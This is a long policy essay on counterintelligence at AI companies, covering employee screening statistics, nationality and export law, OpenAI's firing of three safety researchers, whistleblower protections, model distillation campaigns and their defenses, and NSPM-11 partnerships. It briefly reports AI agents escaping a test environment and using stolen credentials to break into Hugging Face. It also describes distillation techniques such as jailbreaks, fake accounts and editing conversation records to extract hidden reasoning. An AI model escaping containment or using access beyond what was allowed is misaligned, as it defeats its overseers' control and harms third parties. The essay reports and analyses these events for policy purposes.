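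The National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* worked through a similar example, also with 10,000 employees and ten spies, and a test set to catch eight of them. Because a polygraph makes many more errors, about 1,600 people would fail, and all but eight would be innocent. If examiners required stronger signs of deception before failing someone, only about 40 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The council thought that real polygraph screening was almost certainly less accurate than the test in its example. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

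A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving polygraphs to applicants, but the same arithmetic applies to software that scores employees' behavior. Its error rate is very hard to measure, because nobody has a reliable list of which employees were spies. Running it continuously also gives it more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of 10,000 innocent employees each month, it would flag more than 1,100 of them at least once in a year.

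A flag can still be useful as a reason for a closer look. If an analyst spent two hours on each of the 108 people flagged, the review would take five to six weeks, which is little time to spend for a good chance of finding eight spies. If the company suspended everyone flagged, it would lose 100 innocent engineers and still employ the two spies it had not flagged.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. If it also caught eight in ten spies and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, it would pick out about six spies and one innocent person from the 108 people already flagged. But checks often share their errors. An engineer whom the software flags for late-night calls to Shanghai may look suspicious again when an analyst reviews her travel, because she calls and visits her parents there. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 100 innocent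 people, the company would be left with about six spies and 50 innocent people.

Companies should make some responses without waiting for a review. If an account starts copying model weights to an unknown server, the company should block the transfer at once, because a mistaken block delays an engineer's work by an afternoon. The company needs much better evidence before firing someone or reporting her to the FBI, because she could lose her career or her visa.

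### Citizenship, origin and export rules

A company that tries to reduce its risk by avoiding foreign staff may break one of two laws. A section of immigration law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars most employers from rejecting or firing people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not engineers on temporary work visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects those engineers from discrimination based on national origin, meaning where they or their ancestors came from. An AI company may therefore refuse to sponsor work visas for anyone, but it may not sponsor a French engineer and turn away a Chinese one because it distrusts people from China.

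Both laws make exceptions for requirements that the government imposes, but not for a company's own worries about espionage. A company can restrict a job to citizens if a federal contract requires it, and can turn down someone who fails to get a security clearance that the law requires for the job.

Export rules complicate vetting because the US Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in Santa Clara, her employer has exported them to China under the rule and may have needed a licence first. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. It depends on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency rather than birthplace, so a Chinese-born Canadian counts as Canadian.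 Published research is exempt, and an unpublished training method may not be on the control list.

The export rules therefore give a company no reason to treat a permanent resident differently from a citizen. But as part of its export checks, General Motors required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them. The Justice Department concluded that this was unnecessary and discriminatory, and in April 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. To avoid the same problem, an AI company should work out which jobs involve controlled technology, ask every candidate for those jobs the same questions, and keep the answers separate from its check on who may legally work.

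The government can impose much broader restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its employees, from its two newest models, according to *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that it also sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control. A company that obeys such an order has a good defense against a discrimination claim, but it may also lock out people who helped build the model.

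### Screening by conduct or by nationality

Feith's list of what security should address includes privileged access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations, but not nationality. Recent cases support him, since the defendants include a Saudi, a Russian and an Australian as well as Ding, a Chinese citizen. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would also make it easy for China to choose whom to recruit.

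Nationality is a poor screen even if spying is more common in one group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 employees are Chinese citizens and that five of the ten spies are among them. Spying would be four times as common among Chinese citizens as among other staff. Screening by nationality alone would put 2,000 people under suspicion to find five spies, and it would miss the other five. The behavioral program in the earlier example flagged 108 people and found eight of the ten spies.

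Supporters of nationality screening could argue that the two methods work better together, and these numbers give that argument some support. About one in six of the Chinese citizens flagged by the program would be a spy, compared with one in 21 of the other people flagged. But nobody knows the real numbers, and most of the people flagged in either group would be innocent. The company would need to look closely at all of them before acting, so knowing their nationality would not change much.

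A better argument for considering nationality is that some states coerce their citizens abroad and those citizens' relatives. China's security services can threaten an engineer's parents in Chengdu even if she has never done anything suspicious, and monitoring would detect nothing until she started copying files. Constantin reported that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

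Some staff do face this danger, but citizenship is a poor guide to which ones. A naturalized American with parents in Chengdu may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A company can instead tell all its staff how to report threats, put them in touch with the FBI, and promise that they won't lose their jobs for reporting. That promise is hard to keep, because managers may want to take a threatened engineer off the most sensitive project for a while, and if her colleagues see her career stall as a result, the next person threatened may keep quiet. Treating everyone from China as a suspect would also make staff less likely to report threats, as the China Initiative's effect on scientists suggests.

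### The OpenAI dismissals

Monitoring meant to catch spies will also find employees who talk to outsiders for other reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

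OpenAI said that an inquiry had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

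The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

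Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang said OpenAI's complaint was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

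The public cannot tell who is right. The researchers' explanations are specific enough for OpenAI to rebut if they are false, but the company may not be able to do so without revealing the information it wants to protect. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because many people use them for privacy, and they destroy a record that might have cleared an innocent person. They do justify more questions. OpenAI may have asked those questions and found much stronger evidence, but it has not disclosed any.

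Whatever the truth, when a company fires people without a clear public explanation, the remaining staff learn to avoid anything that might look like what those people did. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with such groups. Clear rules would also help the company's security team, because unauthorized disclosures are easier to identify when everyone knows which disclosures are allowed.

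On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for firing. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. Such a promise needs limits, since a document about a dangerous model may also contain a valuable training method.

### What whistleblower law protects

Federal law would give an AI employee in this position little protection. The main whistleblower statute covers government workers, and the protections for private employees mostly depend on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. A warning that a model might escape its test environment may not describe anything illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that most state laws have the same gap, though New York is an exception.

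California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover some safety warnings. It protects employees of frontier AI companies who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Safety researchers like the three at OpenAI probably would qualify, but the law doesn't list METR or Redwood Research as recipients for their reports.

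A separate federal provision bars prosecutions and lawsuits under trade secret law against people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not stop their employer from firing them, and it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

Companies can also discourage warnings through contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

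Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, point out that courts have applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government workers for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

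The proposal would also help counterintelligence. An engineer who copies documents to prove a test was unsafe looks much like a spy in a company's logs. If she can take those documents to a government office that is allowed to receive them, she has less reason to use a private chat, and the security team has fewer innocent people to investigate. The office would need good security, because its records of AI companies' most serious safety problems would interest foreign intelligence services.

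## Copying models through their public interfaces: distillation as a counterintelligence matter

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival copy part of what a model can do without recruiting an employee or breaking into a server. The rival does not need the model's weights, so restricting access to them does not prevent the copying. The company that runs the model also can't just stop providing answers, because it sells them.

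### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. They write a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, collect the teacher's answers and throw out the bad ones. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that, at each point in an answer, the student gives a higher probability to the teacher's next word. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and training then favors answers like those with high grades.

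Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful to copy. Anthropic tested student models trained on output from its Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of real software bugs, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of it, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

A student model may need surprisingly few examples. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions took an open Chinese model, Qwen, and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics. But Qwen already contained a lot of mathematical knowledge, and the examples mostly trained it to use that knowledge in longer reasoning. A developer without a good model to start from would gain much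 less.

AI companies also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some developers permit others to train on their models' output. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, distinguishes authorized distillation from the adversarial kind. Some cases fall between the two. A start-up that pays under its own name and quietly trains a competing product on the answers has probably broken its contract, but it has not hidden its identity. The campaigns that worry governments use false accounts or resellers to get around bans on particular customers and countries.

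### From broken terms to a security complaint

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a reported training cost of about $6 million. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Neither the government nor the companies published that evidence.

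In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' answers automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies' services. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

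| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Account data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of software tools | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
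| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Account data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fit its product plans |

These claims are specific, and Anthropic said other companies had confirmed some of them. But it did not publish the account data, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused and has long supported export controls against China. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

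On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He wrote that they used proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules. He promised to share information with companies and to explore ways of holding the culprits accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no company. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later, which may explain the omission. But the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name.

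In September, Anthropic widened its accusations to seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Alibaba allegedly used about 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 exchanges per account. The campaigns disclosed in February averaged fewer than 700, no more than a busy programmer might need.

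### What the September advisory showed

The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, a much stronger claim than Kratsios had made.

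The agencies listed which American models each company had allegedly copied and which skills it wanted. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they did not say how many accounts were involved or how they had traced the requests. They may have held back these details to protect intelligence sources, which is a common and often good reason, but without them readers can check little of the account.

Some of the agencies' checkable claims are wrong or badly worded. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but most of the listed models came out too late to have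 been used to train the original R1, which caused the alarm. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows this kind of use.

These mistakes do not make the main accusation false. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described similar campaigns, and the agencies can see foreign communications that the companies cannot. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). These documents are better public evidence than the advisory because Chinese organizations wrote them, although using another model's output does not always involve a fake account.

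It is also debatable whether this is counterintelligence. The agencies said that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that a Chinese intelligence service directed them. On the public evidence, the campaigns look mostly like commercial copying that the Chinese state tolerates. But they use false identities and front companies, as spies do, and Chinese military units have bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a serious concern, though anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards however the developer trained it.

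### What the law can reach

Distillation as a technique "is not illegal", as Deccan Chronicle's caption to the Reuters story says, but someone who uses it may still break the law to get another model's answers. American companies could try four kinds of legal claim.

**Trade secrets.** A company cannot easily claim that an answer is secret after selling it to a customer, and federal law allows people to work out how a product was made by studying it. But the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and using false accounts involves misrepresentation. In a 2020 case about insurance prices, a federal appeals court held that copying millions of quotes from a website could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could make a similar argument about millions of its model's answers. It would have a stronger claim to the model's hidden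 reasoning, which it tries to keep from customers. No court has settled whether the answers or the reasoning count as trade secrets.

The main American companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive. A company can close an account that breaks this rule, but to recover damages it has to identify the customer and then collect from a business in China. It may have no contract with someone who bought the answers from a reseller. Contract claims can also fail because they conflict with copyright law. A federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X on that ground in 2024, in a case against a company that had copied X users' public posts.

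The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, holding that a person who is allowed to see information does not break it by using that information for a forbidden purpose. An honest customer who distills a model is therefore probably safe from this charge. A distiller who uses a stolen password, or keeps opening accounts after the company has banned it, faces much more legal risk. A Just Security analysis suggests this law may fit the fraudulent accounts better than trade secret law does, but prosecutors would still struggle to arrest anyone in China.

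**Copyright.** American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so it generally doesn't cover a model's answers. The companies' terms also usually give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

Copyright is also an awkward argument for these companies because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Just Security calls this an obvious counterargument, and it weakens the companies' complaint that someone has learned from their output without paying for the work behind it. It doesn't excuse lying about who you are to get an account, though, so the companies would do better to complain about the fraud.

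### Bills, lists and delayed sanctions

The government can avoid some of these legal questions by using export controls. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. Commerce can add an organization if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organization's activities threaten national security. A panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed no organization for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had been on the list since January 2025, but for allegedly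 helping China's military.

Congress has considered a more formal process. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the networks that sell them accounts. The government would publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favors it partly because the government would have to assess how much each company relies on distillation. After the September advisory, that requirement looks like the bill's best feature, provided the agencies publish enough of their evidence for others to test it.

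Sanctions could also hurt American businesses. Many have built products on Chinese models whose weights are free to download, and full blocking sanctions would make it unclear what they could still use. Other proposals would apply only to the government. H.R. 10670, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon.

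The administration has acted more firmly on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The rule applies whether or not a company distills, but distillers also need chips to train their models on the answers they collect.

### What the defenses cost other users

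Suppose a graduate student in Nairobi wants to know whether chatbots give worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. She opens a new account, sends 50,000 nearly identical questions in a week, and asks the model to explain its reasoning each time. Her research is useful, but to the company her activity looks very much like distillation.

The company might first ask the student who she is. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organizations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers often exploited these routes. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but a large proxy service can pay people to lend it their documents. The student may lack an accepted document, and a journalist or dissident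 may have good reason not to show one. Hackers can also steal the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users.

Usage limits on new accounts intrude less on privacy. They would lengthen the student's project from a week to perhaps two months, which is annoying but tolerable if she can ask for a higher limit. They do little against a distiller with 20,000 accounts unless the company can tell that the accounts are connected.

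To find that out, companies compare payment details, network addresses, timing and the wording of prompts. This is probably the most useful defense, because distillers have to send many similar requests, but it also involves surveillance of every customer. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and the same methods could identify a whistleblower who relied on a false name for protection. A company should therefore delete the data it used for these comparisons after a short period unless it has found something suspicious.

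Anthropic added stronger defenses in 2026. New programming accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with its latest models, which distillers had done to get at hidden reasoning. Software also blocks requests that seem designed to extract the reasoning, and it reportedly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 by mistake. At that rate the student would lose at most about 50 of her questions. But her questions are nearly identical, so the software could easily block nearly all of them or none. Since September 24 Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, so she would pay even for questions blocked by mistake.

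The three agencies went further and advised companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. This is much like handing a foreign officer a false training recipe, but it is the worst of these measures for someone wrongly suspected. A blocked user knows that something has happened, whereas the student, unaware of the change, might publish false findings about medical advice, and a programmer might install faulty code. Companies should refuse service to a suspect account, or slow it down, before they secretly make its answers worse.

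Sharing data between companies helps because a distiller whom Anthropic bans can move to Google the same day. Companies can usually warn each other with a network address or payment fingerprint, without including anyone's conversations. They have shared little so far, partly because their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. A Just Security article recommends that the government issue guidance permitting narrow exchanges, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. Without a way to appeal, a student could lose access to every major model because of one company's error and never learn why.

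Sharing customer data with the government needs stricter limits. Federal law generally bars communications providers from voluntarily giving the government their customers' messages, but it makes an exception when a provider is protecting its own rights or property. If the law covers chatbots, a company could cite distillation as grounds for handing over many conversations without a court order. Investigators seldom need to read a suspected distiller's conversations to learn which accounts work together, and when they do, they can ask a judge for access.

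People in China are harmed most. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A programmer in Chengdu who wants Claude's help with her code has to use the same gray-market resellers as the distillers. These resellers, which the agencies say are known as "transfer stations", deliberately mix ordinary customers' traffic with the distillers'. When Anthropic shuts down a network, ordinary customers lose access too, and they have little basis for complaint because they were not supposed to have it. Resellers can also expose what their customers write. The Hacker News (2026) describes harvested user conversations as one of the distillers' sources.

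The defenses seem to work for now. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the defenses cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The company can only count the distillers it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller. But companies rarely give up a lot of revenue just for appearances, and Anthropic turned away paying customers who used trillions of tokens.

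### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model could have contained text written by other AI models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had been trained without OpenAI's examples. But results from other laboratories that had tried DeepSeek's training method suggested that it worked well without them.

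That is good evidence about the original R1 but no evidence about the models that Chinese companies trained in 2026. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, says distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Kratsios concedes in his memo, as quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Both statements are easier to defend than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

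The number of exchanges does not show how much DeepSeek gained from them. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the text that DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V3. But a small amount of data can make a difference, as the Stanford researchers needed only 1,000 examples to improve Qwen's mathematics. DeepSeek could have learned something valuable from 150,000 well-chosen exchanges and still have developed most of its model's abilities itself.

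A better test of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation is what happens when they can get fewer answers from American models. Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies' defenses had improved, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests Z.AI relied on distillation quite heavily. But on November 23 it released a smaller model, which it says matches much larger ones because of a new design. The new limits on overseas chips could delay the flagship further, and Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing power would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. If Chinese companies fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was reduced distillation or a lack of chips.

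## Partnerships between intelligence agencies and AI companies

An AI company can close a suspicious account or suspend an engineer, but it usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service was involved. An intelligence agency may know that but have no access to the company's logs. The Biden and Trump administrations both responded by encouraging agencies and companies to cooperate. They might exchange data about customers and employees, who have little say in this and may never hear about it.

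### Older ways of working with business

The FBI has warned businesses about foreign spies since the Cold War. Its best-known program, InfraGard, began in Cleveland in 1996. It gives business people whom the FBI has vetted threat bulletins and a contact at the local field office. Members don't have to report anything or improve their security, which makes the program cheap and easy to join. The vetting failed in 2022, when a hacker got in by posing as the chief executive of a financial company, then offered a database of more than 80,000 members for sale.

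A company that wants classified contracts must get clearances for its senior managers, disclose foreign ownership, run an insider-threat program, report suspicious contacts and accept inspections by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. In return it gets the work, and it can usually charge much of the security cost to the government. This bargain depends on the government being an important customer. Frontier AI companies earn most of their money elsewhere, so the rules have never covered many of their most valuable secrets.

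The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from customer lawsuits and from regulators' charges of collusion when they give the government or other companies technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server. Sharing under the Act is voluntary and unpaid. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

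The law does not cover conduct that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service, so an AI company cannot be sure of protection if it shares details of a distiller who paid for a real account. Protection would be more likely if the distiller had used stolen passwords. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. But he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

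The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse several times and revived it through short-term spending bills, most recently until December 11, 2026. On December 8 the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the law again, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. 35 business groups have requested a ten-year renewal, which the House's annual defense bill would grant but the Senate's version would not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

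Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants Congress to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul's opponents say he is confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials, CISA. But his concern also applies to AI companies, because an official who calls every week about spies could also mention chatbot answers he dislikes. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace Paul as chair in January, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Daniel has not seen much change in how companies share information, though he thinks the uncertainty may discourage newcomers.

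### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024, President Biden set out a policy on protecting AI companies in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). He told officials to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would better detect foreign threats to the AI industry, and to list weak points in the industry's supply chain. He also made attracting skilled foreigners a national security priority. But he promised companies only "appropriate Government assistance", as necessary.

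NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, describes the help in more detail and does not repeat the language about foreign talent. It also runs the security partnerships through the NSA's AI Security Center. Under NSM-25, that center handled classified tests of whether models could help hackers, while companies' main contact for voluntary model testing was the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute.

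In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" between the memorandums. In counterintelligence, one continuity is that both rely on companies' consent. But the change of contact from a civilian standards institute to the NSA matters, because the NSA collects intelligence on foreigners, who make up a large share of the companies' customers. The institute has no reason to want information about those customers.

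Biden's White House had also issued a framework that banned some government uses of AI and required extra checks on others. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, criticizes NSPM-11 for offering nothing similar. It also objects that part of the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens have constitutional rights too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 called NSM-25 a source of "ideological mandates" and described civil liberties as "non-negotiable".

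EPIC is right that a promise is a poor substitute for a list of banned uses. The wording about citizens probably changes nobody's legal rights, because a president cannot remove those rights by memorandum and the same clause requires agencies to follow the Constitution and privacy laws. It could still mislead an official who is writing guidance on AI engineers, many of whom are permanent residents. But the old framework governed how agencies used AI, so restoring it would not settle which customer records an AI company may hand over.

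### What section 4(c) offers

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The section does not name the FBI, which would investigate most spies inside those companies. The memorandum's call for "deep, proactive partnerships" is in another clause, which is about getting the best models to officials quickly.

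Threat intelligence is probably the most useful item on the list. Suppose the NSA learns that a Chinese military unit has rented 40 servers to attack an AI company. It can give the company the servers' addresses without revealing how it found them, and the company can block those addresses within minutes. A warning that a particular engineer is in contact with a foreign intelligence officer is harder to pass on, because it might expose a source. The agency might have to share it only with someone at the company who has a clearance, and that person could not tell the engineer's manager why the engineer should lose access to a project.

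In **joint red-team exercises**, which are simulated attacks, the NSA's hackers could test a company's defenses better than most private firms could, because they know how foreign services break into networks. They would also learn the company's weaknesses. The government already has a process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wants the NSA to evaluate how well it identifies AI vulnerabilities. Before the exercise begins, a company should ask for a written promise that it will be told about every flaw the testers find.

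**Help with personnel vetting** would let companies use intelligence that private background checks miss, though they would still have to follow laws against hiring discrimination.

**Data center security** covers buildings as well as networks. Agencies could, for example, inspect power equipment for hidden remote access or advise on keeping intruders away from servers. Section 4(c) also offers joint research that companies cannot do alone and technical support like that for defense contractors. The NSA gives those contractors free services such as blocking connections to known malicious sites.

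### How willing is willing?

Section 3(b) of the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. The rule also applies to subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn these policies into contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

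Declining a security partnership would probably not violate any of the policies in Section 2, which mostly apply to agencies. The policy most likely to affect a company prohibits suppliers from being able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

But companies have seen that a dispute with the Pentagon can lose them government business. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. An executive at one of them could legally refuse the NSA's offer of a red-team exercise but might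 worry that refusing would hurt the company's chances of another contract.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the government offers contracts and security partnerships as incentives and can terminate them as a penalty. He thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance, and wants Congress to settle it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that this administration will respect limits on its own power. The White House responds that commanders and agency heads remain accountable through a chain of command that leads to the president, but this offers little protection if the president is the one breaking the rules.

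Section 3(b) allows waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. Agencies could therefore keep warning a company after ending its other contracts, which makes sense because foreign intelligence services will still be interested in its models. It would be better not to require a waiver. If security help never depended on a company's other dealings with the government, its executives could accept or refuse it on its merits.

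### What the agencies had done by December 2026

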